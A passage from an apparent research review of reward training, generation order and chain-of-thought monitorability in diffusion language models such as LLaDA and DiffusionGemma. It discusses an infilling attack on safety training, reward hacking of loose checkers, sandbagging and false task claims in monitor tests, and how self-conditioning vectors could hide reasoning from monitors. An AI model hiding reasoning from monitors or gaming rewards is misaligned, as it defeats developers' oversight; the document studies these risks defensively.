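*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that remains even when the bound is estimated perfectly. The bound lies below the true log-probability, so raising it from $-12$ to $-9$ for a good answer forces the true value up to at least $-9$. For a bad answer, training lowers the bound, but the true value doesn't have to fall with it. If the true value is $-10$ and the bound falls from $-12$ to $-20$, the true value can stay at $-10$, and the model would then give the bad answer as often as before.

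This can happen with a two-token answer, which the model can reveal in two orders. The answer's probability is the average over both orders. Suppose each order gives 0.2. The true probability is then 0.2, and the bound, which averages the logarithms, is $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.6$. If training cuts the first order's probability to 0.0002 and leaves the second alone, the bound drops to about $-5.1$, as if the answer had become 30 times rarer, but the true probability only halves, to 0.1. As the first order's probability approaches zero, the bound falls towards minus infinity, while the true probability never falls below 0.1. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient pushes training in this direction, because it acts most strongly on whichever probability is already smallest.

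This could matter for safety training, which often works by penalizing harmful answers. A developer who monitored the bound might conclude that a harmful answer had become very rare when it was still likely in some orders. An attacker who can fix text on the canvas has some control over the order, and could choose one in which the harmful answer is still likely.

SPG (Sandwiched Policy Gradient) uses the lower bound for answers with a positive advantage and an upper bound for the rest. For each token, the upper bound averages probabilities and then takes the logarithm, so a single tiny probability has little effect on it. With the settings in the experiments, the full upper bound includes a constant that grows with the number of denoising steps. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so training can ignore it. But it weakens the theoretical guarantee, because a bound far above the true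 value can fall a long way without forcing the true value down.

The argument for SPG therefore depends on its results. Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA with four ways of treating bad answers and averaged accuracy over three answer lengths.

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Push down the lower bound | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
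| Push down the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Push down a mix of both | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Using the lower bound works much better than ignoring bad answers, so in practice it usually moves the true probability in the right direction. The mix adds 1.0 to 7.6 points. The mix works better than the upper bound alone because the upper bound is harder to estimate from a few maskings, which makes training slower and less stable.

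The choice of which tokens to mask when estimating the bound, a less prominent part of SPG, had as large an effect. LLaDA wrote its answers in these experiments from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens, so any finished blocks were followed by one partly masked block and then fully masked ones. Earlier methods estimated the bound with masks scattered over the whole answer, a pattern that never occurs during this kind of sampling. When SPG masked answers in the sampler's pattern, accuracy on Countdown rose from 62.8 to 69.9 percent with the mixed bound and from 45.4 to 69.3 percent with the upper bound alone. The trained models also kept their lead over those from other methods when Wang and colleagues switched to different block sizes or a random order, so the benefit of SPG was not limited to one sampler.

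### Denoising as a decision process

If training on canvases that resemble the sampler's helps, an obvious next step is to train on canvases the sampler produced. This means treating denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt and the partly filled canvas, and the action is the choice of which positions to commit and which tokens to put there. Each action leads to a new canvas, and the reward comes only when the text is finished.

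This view removes the missing probability. The probability of an answer covers every possible order of writing it, but a training run records the order that the model did use. If a step adds the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to a canvas $z$, the probability of the step, once the sampler has chosen the positions, is

$$p_\theta(y_1 \mid z)\; p_\theta(y_2 \mid z) \cdots p_\theta(y_m \mid z)$$

One pass gives every factor exactly. In the Eiffel Tower example, the first step kept "Eiffel" and "Tower". If the network gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the step's probability was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

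The difficulty is the computation and memory required, since an answer written in 128 steps needs 128 passes with stored intermediate results. Wang and colleagues rebuilt one such method, which sends gradients through every step. On eight A100 chips, an update took 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.6 for SPG. Exact probabilities do not help much if every step still receives the same credit, and the step-by-step method was also less accurate than SPG, scoring 46.1 percent on Countdown against 69.9.

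#### Credit for individual steps

Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, address both problems with a method called PACT. It scores only 16 of the 128 steps in each answer and gives each step its own credit, based on how much it improved the prospects of the unfinished answer. They define the potential of a canvas $x$ as

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid x\big]$$

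This is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the canvas, where $r$ is the final reward and $\beta$ is a constant that they set to 0.1. The ideal policy then changes the reference model's probability for each step by the ratio of the potentials after and before it:

$$\frac{\text{ideal probability of the step}}{\text{reference probability of the step}} = \frac{h(\text{canvas after the step})}{h(\text{canvas before the step})}$$

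Suppose the reference model would complete a half-filled canvas correctly 20 percent of the time. If committing a certain number raises this chance to 40 percent, the potential roughly doubles, and the ideal policy takes that step twice as often as the reference model would. If another number lowers the chance to 10 percent, the ideal policy chooses it half as often. A step that doesn't change the chance keeps the probability it had under the reference model, even if the finished answer turns out to be right.

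The true potentials are unknown, so a small extra network learns to estimate them from the model's internal state. Training reduces two errors together. One is the gap between each step's change in probability and its change in estimated potential. The other is the gap between the estimates and the finished answers' rewards. The second error uses $r/\beta$ as its target because it is more stable than the exponential. Singh and Belilovsky acknowledge that this target only approximates the ideal.

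The table gives their comparison for LLaDA with 256-token answers. MAPG and DTM are two other methods from 2026. MAPG also trains the choice of positions, and DTM adjusts the model's predictions on constructed canvases towards those that lead to higher rewards.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 32.4 | 24.2 | 26.9 |
| d1 | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
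| SPG | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| MAPG | 85.9 | 42.2 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| DTM | 81.6 | 36.0 | 81.3 | 99.2 |
| PACT | 89.1 | 44.4 | 79.9 | 99.5 |

Scores have improved greatly since d1, especially on the two puzzles. Small differences between the recent methods are less meaningful. PACT's lead in competition mathematics is about one standard error, and its lead in Sudoku is less than one puzzle. Most rows come from each method's own paper, and the settings differ somewhat. For example, the Sudoku scores here are higher than Zhao and colleagues' because the prompt included three solved examples. Results can also be hard to reproduce. The paper on AGRPO, another method that trains on individual steps, reports 79.7 percent on Countdown in its current version and 40.0 percent in an earlier one. Singh and Belilovsky got 42.2 percent when they ran its code.

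PACT uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's choice of tokens. Singh and Belilovsky also tried two ways of training the order in which the model fills positions, but accuracy in school mathematics fell from 89.1 percent to 87.7 percent with one and 88.6 percent with the other.

Training on the sampler's own path may leave a model vulnerable to the infilling attack. The model trains only on canvases it tends to produce, and the attack supplies ones it would almost never produce. Recovery Alignment, Yamabe and Sakuma's fix, also uses rewards, but it starts from partly harmful canvases for this reason. A developer who used an efficient method such as PACT for safety training would probably have to add such canvases.

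### DiffusionGemma's second stage

DiffusionGemma, a model about three times the size of LLaDA, was also trained with rewards. After supervised fine-tuning, it wrote well when allowed up to 192 denoising steps per canvas. With a limit of 48, it often began a sound argument and then got stuck repeating the same words. Google DeepMind used reward training to both improve the answers and reduce the number of steps.

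The model acts as its own teacher. It generates answers with a high step limit, and a reward function scores them. A single update then makes high-reward answers more likely and trains the model to reach the teacher's results in fewer steps. As training continues, the model's predictions become more certain, so the sampler's stopping rule ends each canvas sooner and the next round of training uses shorter denoising runs. Google DeepMind found it worthwhile to continue after the reward had stopped rising, because the model kept getting faster.

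This stage raised the average score on graduate-level science and programming by 10 points and increased the output from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. Those figures are for the combined method, so they do not show the effect of the rewards alone.

The answers also became almost half as long, whereas autoregressive models tend to learn from reward training to write longer reasoning before they answer. Google DeepMind lists the brevity among the model's limitations because longer reasoning usually improves results. Shorter answers also leave less written reasoning and fewer intermediate canvases for anyone monitoring the model to read.

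### From predicting text to earning rewards

Ordinary training rewards a model for matching its data. If 20 percent of the texts that begin a certain way end in a correct solution, the best prediction gives correct solutions a probability of 20 percent. Reward training changes the target. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model, the best policy is

$$p^\star(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

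Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy solves the problem 40 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for PACT, it solves it 99.98 percent of the time. The model still uses what it learned about text, but it now produces text that scores well rather than text that is likely to come next.

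The formula applies to whatever the reward function rewards, including wrong answers it accepts by mistake. For example, a model might hardly ever solve a problem whose checker accepts a certain kind of nonsense. If the reference model writes that nonsense once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ writes it about 96 percent of the time. The same arithmetic holds for autoregressive models.

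Diffusion makes it harder to penalize a model for drifting from its reference model during training. Developers can use exact probabilities to calculate how far an autoregressive model has drifted, but d1 has to use its one-pass estimate, which ignores dependence between tokens. SPG leaves the penalty out because Wang and colleagues consider it unclear how to apply it correctly to diffusion models. A model could therefore change more than its developers intended.

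Rewards also shape different intermediate steps in a diffusion model. An autoregressive model's intermediate steps are words that remain in the text, while a diffusion model's also include drafts that disappear, and a reward for the finished text doesn't directly score what those drafts contain. PACT selects each intermediate step for its effect on the final reward, which is relevant to whether such a model is more goal-directed than a plain predictor.

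### Evidence on side effects

Three side effects are the main concern. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, as with the nonsense above. Emergent misalignment means that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Loss of refusal means that a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. All three occur in autoregressive models.

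The published results for d1, GDPO, SPG and PACT are accuracy scores for mathematics, puzzles and code, which can't be used to detect any of the three. The rewards leave some room for hacking. For example, PACT's reward for Sudoku is based on the share of empty cells filled correctly, so a model can get most of the reward without solving a puzzle. The trained model solved 99.5 percent of puzzles, so it evidently did not rely on partial solutions. Ma and colleagues name the fragility of reward design as one of three main obstacles to using reward-trained diffusion models in practice, though their survey also covers models for images, robotics and science.

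The one useful comparison for refusal is between LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, which is LLaDA after preference training. Two teams each sent both models the same harmful requests. On HarmBench, LLaDA 1.5's rate of harmful answers was one or two points lower than LLaDA's in both studies, a difference that could be chance. The infilling attack worked equally well on both. Training on 350,000 preference pairs therefore made the model better at mathematics and following instructions without clearly strengthening or weakening its refusals. This is only partly reassuring about reinforcement learning, because searching for answers that earn a reward changes a model more freely than learning from fixed comparisons.

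MMaDA, which also started from LLaDA, is more worrying. Its developers designed a version of GRPO for it, and in Wen and colleagues' tests it gave harmful answers much more often than LLaDA. But MMaDA was also trained on images and written-out reasoning, and either could have weakened its refusals even without reinforcement learning.

A cleaner test would be easy to run because PACT trains a small set of added parameters and leaves LLaDA's own weights unchanged, so switching them off restores the original model. Researchers could send the same harmful requests with the added parameters on and off to see whether reward training changed the refusals. To test for reward hacking, they could leave a known gap in the Countdown checker, such as accepting answers that use the same number twice, and count how often the trained model exploits it. Running the same experiment on an autoregressive model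 of similar ability would show whether diffusion makes any difference.

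## Do they settle the end of an answer before the beginning?

Diffusion language models sometimes settle the end of an answer before the beginning, but usually only in part. DiffusionGemma settles roughly how long its answer will be before it chooses the words, and it can write the central part of a program before the lines above it. But in ordinary prose, mathematics and code, it mostly fixes words from left to right. LLaDA and Dream also tend to do this under common settings.

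The order matters because each fixed token becomes input for the positions still unfilled. If a diffusion model fixes a conclusion first, it generates the rest of the text to fit it, which is a form of looking ahead. An autoregressive model can prepare for a later word only in its internal activations, because it hasn't generated that word yet.

### Three cases from DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, the model was almost certain that every position beyond 55 would be padding, the end-of-text tokens that fill unused space. The finished answer had 50 tokens. The padding probabilities also give an expected length:

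$$\mathbb{E}_t[L] = \sum_i \big(1 - p_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability at step $t$ that position $i$ holds padding. If this probability is 0 in the first 40 positions, 0.5 in the next 20, and 1 after that, the expected length is 40 + 10 = 50. When Engels and colleagues varied how many sentences they asked for, the estimate was close to the final length after one step and almost exact after three. The prompt states how many sentences to write, so the length is easy to predict early.

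The second case shows later text changing earlier text. The question was "How many square numbers are there between 400 and 800?", and the prompt told the model to answer before giving its reasoning. At step 4 the leading answer was 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps the model filled in its reasoning, including the square roots of the two endpoints, and the answer changed to 8. The correct answer is 8, because the squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. Including 400 itself would give 9.

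This correction failed in other runs, where a wrong answer and the words around it stopped changing before the reasoning had settled. This was common when the right answer needed a different number of tokens, because correcting it would have meant moving all the words after it, but it also happened when the lengths matched. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model can correct itself only if its answer stays uncertain until the reasoning has settled.

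In the third case, DiffusionGemma wrote a Python function that works on a list of integers. It began with the function's name and the markers around the code, then wrote the main loop, and then filled in the variables and comments that come before the loop. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern with many coding prompts. They chose all three cases for being interesting and leave open how often such behavior occurs.

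### How close generation is to left to right

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured the order directly. They recorded the step at which DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepted each token, and compared this order with the order of the text using Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of token pairs in which the left one came first, and $D$ is the number in which the right one did. If a sampler accepts four tokens in the order first, third, second, fourth, then five of the six pairs run left to right and $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Strict left-to-right writing gives 1, and no tendency either way gives 0.

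DiffusionGemma accepts many tokens in the same step, so Asaria and colleagues used a version of tau that adjusts for ties. The last column of the table can be approximated from the other two.

| Task | Tau | Pairs accepted in the same step (%) | Other pairs with the left token first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 28 | 80 |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 49 | 80 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19 | 84 |
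| Factual questions | 0.46 | 50 | 83 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11 | 77 |
| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 72 | 46 |

DiffusionGemma clearly tends to settle text from left to right on every task except JSON, where the format fixes much of the text in advance. The tendency is stronger over longer distances. For mathematics, Asaria and colleagues report a tau of 0.59 when comparing groups of 4 tokens and 0.91 when comparing groups of 64. The model therefore moves through a canvas roughly from left to right, but fills in nearby words out of order.

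These figures exclude padding. With padding included, tau drops to about −0.9, because the sampler accepts the unused space at the end of the canvas first. This fits the photosynthesis example, in which the model settled the length before the words.

The measurements are limited to 20 prompts per task and can't show any order within a step. The sampler also dropped tokens after accepting them, 7.5 times per answer on average, although tau was similar in the 220 of 600 answers where this never happened.

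#### Masked models and their settings

*DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies two other measures to masked diffusion models, including its own 7-billion-parameter coding model. The global measure is how often the sampler fills the leftmost gap. The local measure is how often it fills the position directly after the one it just filled. If it fills five positions in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, it fills the leftmost gap in four of five steps, but only one of its four moves goes to the next position. Both measures equal 1 for an autoregressive model.

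Gong and colleagues found the diffusion models closer to 1 than to 0 on both measures. Dream and DiffuCoder, which began as autoregressive models, wrote in a more left-to-right order than LLaDA. The models filled the leftmost gap less consistently in code than in mathematics, perhaps because a program's parts depend on one another in both directions.

Part of the tendency to work from left to right comes from the sampling rule. The sampler keeps the network's most confident predictions, and at the first step these are for the positions right after the prompt, where the context is closest. Raising DiffuCoder's temperature, a setting that adds randomness, made the order in which it filled positions more varied, as well as its choice of words. Reinforcement learning also made the model less likely to fill the leftmost gap next.

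Traces in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) show that the order in which a model fills in its answer depends heavily on the settings. LLaDA wrote neatly from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens, but without blocks it left scattered gaps that it filled much later. Dream's default sampler also worked approximately from left to right. With the temperature at zero and no filter on unlikely tokens, Dream malfunctioned and filled the canvas from right to left, fixing so many end-of-text tokens first that only three tokens of a truncated answer remained.

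The type of diffusion may matter too. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) reports less left-to-right bias within a block for a 3-billion-parameter model that denoises numerical vectors instead of discrete tokens.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Settling the answer early can make it less accurate. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA on competition mathematics problems with a canvas of 512 tokens. In 73.9 percent of responses, the model fixed the final answer before the median token of the reasoning that precedes it in the text. When they restricted the sampler to positions close to the leftmost gap, accuracy rose by 8.1 points.

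LLaDA fixed its answers early partly because it had limited space. On the 512-token canvas, it typically wrote 77 percent of its reasoning after fixing the answer. With 1,024 tokens, that fell to 2 percent, and the restriction improved accuracy by only 0.4 points. Dream wrote almost none of its reasoning after the answer at any length.

Yeom and colleagues tested whether early answers cause errors. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position for the answer, which they kept masked until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they instead delayed a reasoning token that the sampler would otherwise have fixed at about the same time as the answer. LLaDA's accuracy was 90.0 percent when they delayed the answer and 87.5 percent when they delayed the reasoning token. Dream scored 69.7 and 55.8 percent. The reserved position made both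 models answer far earlier than they normally do, so the effect in ordinary text may be smaller.

An early answer can be more than a guess, because the network processes the whole question at every step. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that models could decode up to 99 percent of instances correctly in half the usual steps.

The same sampling rule can also delay an answer. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with values hidden in a long passage and asked them to print the answer before the reasoning. LLaDA revealed the answer to a simple sum after about 10 of 256 steps, and the answer to a nested formula after about 203. It was less confident about harder answers, so the sampler left them until later. Even with the delay, LLaDA got only about 1 percent of the nested formulas right.

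Putting the answer first lowered LLaDA's accuracy on these problems from 69.0 to 57.3 percent, and lowered the accuracy of the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B from 91.8 to 29.4 percent. When the sampler forced LLaDA to write from left to right, its accuracy still fell less than Qwen's, from 64.0 to 47.2 percent, so a flexible order explains only part of the difference.

In both experiments, the sampler first fixed whatever the network was most confident about, whether or not that was a good place to start. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) describes a drawback of working in this order. Words such as "therefore" and "since" often mark points where an argument could go several ways, and a sampler that can choose its own order leaves them until later. By then, the surrounding text has settled most of the direction, so the model explores fewer lines of reasoning.

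### Planning puzzles

Puzzles provide the best evidence that generating tokens in a free order can help. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) reported that a diffusion model solved 91.5 percent of Countdown problems and every Sudoku, while its autoregressive counterpart solved 45.8 percent of the Countdown problems and 20.7 percent of the Sudokus. The diffusion model was small and specialised for the task.

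In 2025, Ye and colleagues compared general-purpose base models. The table gives their scores.

| Task | Dream 7B (diffusion) | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 7B (autoregressive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 16.0 | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| Sudoku | 81.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 |
| Trip planning | 17.8 | – | 3.6 |

Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, so the comparison is closer than most, but part of the difference may come from the further training during conversion.

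Sudoku is easier when the blanks can be filled in any order. An autoregressive model must fill the first blank first, even if two digits still fit there. A diffusion model can begin with a blank that has only one possible digit, and filling it may rule out one of the two digits for the first blank. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that masked models tend to fill the easier blanks first. This strategy postpones hard decisions and doesn't require the model to foresee the finished grid.

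Countdown is closer to planning. One way to reach 40 from 3, 7 and 4 is to add 3 and 7, then multiply by 4. An autoregressive model that works in this order must commit to "3 + 7 = 10" before it writes the multiplication, whereas a diffusion model could fix the multiplication first and then fill in a sum that makes 10. The advantage looks smaller, though, when both kinds of model train on the puzzle. *LaDiR* (2025), which adds diffusion over internal vectors to a language model, beat a fine-tuned LLaMA 8B by more than 25 percent and a fine-tuned LLaDA 8B by more than 20 percent on four-number Countdown. Those margins suggest that LLaDA was only slightly ahead of LLaMA.

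Puzzle scores also depend heavily on test settings and training. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA's chat version solves 5.7 percent of Sudoku puzzles with 128-token outputs and 27.7 percent with 256. Reinforcement learning with SPG raises the 128-token score to 82.9 percent. DiffusionGemma, a larger model, solved no Sudoku puzzles until Google DeepMind fine-tuned it for the task.

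Success on puzzles has not carried over to reasoning in general. DiffusionGemma did worse at competition mathematics when it generated text by diffusion than when the same weights were used to generate it left to right. Zhong and colleagues found that masked diffusion models still lag behind autoregressive models of similar size, mainly because predicting tokens in parallel weakens the links between them.

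#### Reversed text

Completing text backwards is a different skill from settling the end of an answer first. In the poem test by Nie and colleagues, LLaDA 8B's scores differed less between the two directions than Qwen2.5 7B's, mostly because LLaDA scored much lower forwards, at 48.8 percent against 75.9. Its backward lead of 4.4 points could be chance, since the test had only 496 pairs of lines. The backward task measures whether a model can recall a memorised line from the one after it, which doesn't require a plan.

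### Look-ahead in autoregressive models

A model that writes from left to right can still plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts a 2025 interpretability study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, an autoregressive model, completes a rhyming couplet. Internal features for possible rhymes such as "habit" and "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing the "habit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so the planned rhyme partly determined those words.

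This doesn't happen in every poem or every model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that the original researchers found features for planned words in only about half of their poems. It also found no plan at the line break in small open models, which chose the rhyme when they reached it.

Larger models show more signs of preparation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from a model's internal state. As Qwen, Gemma and Llama models got larger, this information became concentrated at the end of the first line and the line break. A classifier can show that the information is there but not that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced a less demanding mechanism, in which larger models retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line as they near the end of the second.

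The two designs thus differ partly in where they prepare a rhyme. An autoregressive model has to hold a future rhyme in its internal state, while a diffusion model can also put it on the canvas. A direct comparison could measure when the rhyme word appears on DiffusionGemma's canvas and check whether Gemma 4's internal state represents the same word at the line break.

### Planning a text and planning to affect the world

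All of these experiments concern planning within a text. A rhyme has to match another word, and a Sudoku digit has to fit its grid. The model can meet both requirements without predicting what anyone will do with the result. Planning to affect the world would mean choosing words for their consequences, such as writing an email so that its reader approves a payment.

Fixing later words first is neither necessary nor sufficient for that kind of planning. DiffusionGemma fixes padding early, but the padding serves no purpose beyond the text. An autoregressive agent can list actions and then carry them out one by one while writing every word in order. Whether any kind of look-ahead amounts to having goals is a separate question.

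Real-world tasks also tend to need more than one canvas. DiffusionGemma can revise and reorder text only within its current canvas of 256 tokens. Once it sends a command to another program, it can't change the command, and it continues from the reply in a new canvas, as an autoregressive model would.

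## Can people follow their reasoning while they denoise?

People can follow much of DiffusionGemma's reasoning while it denoises. It is the only diffusion language model whose reasoning has been audited in detail. Engels and colleagues found that a monitor can learn about as much from its finished answers as from Gemma 4's. They also found that a few readable tokens per position carry nearly all the useful information from one denoising step to the next. But the model they tested has a small canvas, and in one of their examples it relied on a digit that later disappeared from the text.

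Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can check this text for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a coding test, which often appears only there. The day after Google presented Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, a LessWrong post, *Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?*, asked whether this kind of monitoring could extend to diffusion models or whether their intermediate states would be too incoherent to read. One commenter guessed that it would not carry over very well.

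### Opaque serial depth

Chain-of-thought monitoring works partly because an autoregressive model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step calculation before it has to write a token. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, where people can read it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this limit into a number. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or applies a function to one. The depth of the network is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that does the same job:

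$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes the function $f$, and $P$ is any path from the circuit's input to its output. The definition excludes extremely large circuits because a giant table of every possible answer would otherwise count as shallow.

A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9, counted as operations that must run one after another. The first layer needs 2, a multiplication and an activation function. The second needs 4: a multiplication, two rounds of pairwise addition to sum four numbers, and an activation function. The output needs 3, a multiplication and two rounds of addition. With eight units per layer, the depth rises only to 11, because most of the extra operations run in parallel.

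Opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of operations that must run one after another between two points that people can read. In an autoregressive model, every token is readable, so the longest stretch is one pass through the network. If a model fed its raw internal state back into itself 100 times before writing anything, the stretch would be about 100 passes. If a diffusion model carries only tokens from one step to the next, its longest stretch is also one pass, however many steps it takes.

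DiffusionGemma also passes on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so its depth depends on whether people can read them. Engels and colleagues calculated the depth for both cases, with the vectors counted as readable and as unreadable.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
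| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 denoising steps. DiffusionGemma usually takes 12 to 16, which would lower the figure to roughly seven to ten times Gemma 4's. The ratios are approximate because the software that computes these bounds also counts a sorting operation used only for efficiency. This probably explains why a larger Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, has a smaller bound of 13,750.

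### Self-conditioning vectors

Where DiffusionGemma's sampler has put random tokens back on the canvas, nothing remains of what the model had predicted there. Self-conditioning passes that information on separately. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network. For each position $i$, the model averages all the embeddings $e_v$, weighted by the probabilities it has just predicted:

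$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, e_v$$

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3, the vector is $0.7\,e_{\text{Paris}} + 0.3\,e_{\text{Lyon}}$. A small network transforms this vector and adds it to the embedding of the token on the canvas. The next step therefore receives information about both "Paris" and "Lyon".

The vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so these vectors could in principle carry a lot of information that nobody would notice. For instance, a model could store an intermediate result in the tiny probabilities of unrelated tokens.

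### Testing whether the vectors are readable

To test whether DiffusionGemma needs any such hidden information, Engels and colleagues removed it. At every position and every step, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, a fourth has 0.02, and the last 0.03 is scattered across other tokens. With a cutoff of 3 percent, the first three keep their values. Dividing the other 0.05 equally among all remaining tokens erases any pattern in it.

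DiffusionGemma scored as well as before on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science when the vectors kept only the top 8 tokens, and also when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3 percent. The team didn't retrain the model for either restriction, so the results show that the released version doesn't depend on the discarded information for these tasks, at least on average. Individual problems might still depend on it, and the team lists finding such problems as an open question.

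Another gap in the test is that it doesn't change the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens, which could also carry information. Someone who reads only "Paris, Lyon" misses the 0.7 and 0.3 that the next denoising step receives.

#### What the surviving tokens are

A short list of tokens is useful to a reader only if the tokens mean something. To check whether they do, the team ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sorted the surviving tokens at every step. A token counted as interpretable if it matched the final token at its position or at one of the ten positions on either side, or if it was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to one of those. The team grouped the rest as "other".

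With the 3 percent cutoff, more than 85 percent of the tokens were interpretable even in the first steps. Most were early guesses at the final text. With the top-8 rule, a smaller share of the tokens was interpretable, especially late in the process. By then the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

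The 85 percent is hard to explain by chance, because the rule accepts at most about 1,070 tokens at any position, less than half a percent of the vocabulary. Common tokens pass easily, though, since a comma will match almost anywhere in ordinary prose. The rule can also be too strict, because a token that contributes to the reasoning and then disappears may be classified as "other" even if anyone could read it.

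### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Most monitors would read the finished text rather than the drafts. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its written output. Engels and colleagues measured it with twelve tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025.

Nine of the tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and the monitor has to tell from the response whether the prompt contained the change. Two use problems that require a particular theorem and check whether the monitor can find that theorem in the reasoning. The last removes an image the task depends on, to see whether the model falsely claims to have done the task and whether the monitor notices.

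The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches times the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of positive cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of negative ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The two models had similar scores, but only six of the twelve tests allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one model hardly reacted to the changed prompt. In the missing-image test, DiffusionGemma never made a false claim, so there was nothing to detect. The excluded tests include lying about a task and deliberately failing questions to avoid deletion, the two closest to what safety monitors look for. The six comparable tests covered hints, a user's stated opinion and theorems.

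#### Two confounders

DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test, and neither model has a setting that would let researchers equalize the lengths. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning should therefore have lowered its scores, so it is somewhat more impressive that they were similar to Gemma 4's.

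A bigger problem for the comparison is that answers can span many canvases. DiffusionGemma can revise text only within its 256-token canvas, about a long paragraph. The monitorability tests include graduate-level science questions, and in Google DeepMind's benchmarks DiffusionGemma used an average of 5,647 tokens on such questions, or about 22 canvases. A monitor reading an answer of that length sees one paragraph follow another from left to right, much as it would with Gemma 4, so the tests could miss a drop in monitorability within a single canvas. Engels and colleagues suggest new tests in which all the reasoning fits into 256 tokens.

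### Readable drafts that don't explain themselves

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means being able to read each draft, from algorithmic transparency, which means knowing how the model got from one draft to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a canvas that reads "The answer is 8" after one step and "The answer is 7" after the next. A reader can tell that the model's best guess changed, but not why. An autoregressive model's chain of thought often includes the reason, because the model learned from text in which people wrote down their reasons.

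Some of DiffusionGemma's drafts can't be read as a single text because of token smearing, in which the model predicts a word before determining its position and spreads the probability over several neighbouring positions. When Engels and colleagues asked for a program that checks for balanced brackets, the word "bracket" appeared across much of the program's description before settling into its final places. They saw no smearing when the model continued a Collatz sequence. Each number in such a sequence is calculated from the one before it, so the model can't predict much of the sequence early enough to spread it across positions.

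Sequence smearing involves whole stretches of text. In the question about square numbers, before DiffusionGemma first answered 9, a draft mixed two versions of the response. One began with a single-digit answer and the other with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit shifted every later word along by one position, so for a time each of those positions held a candidate from each version.

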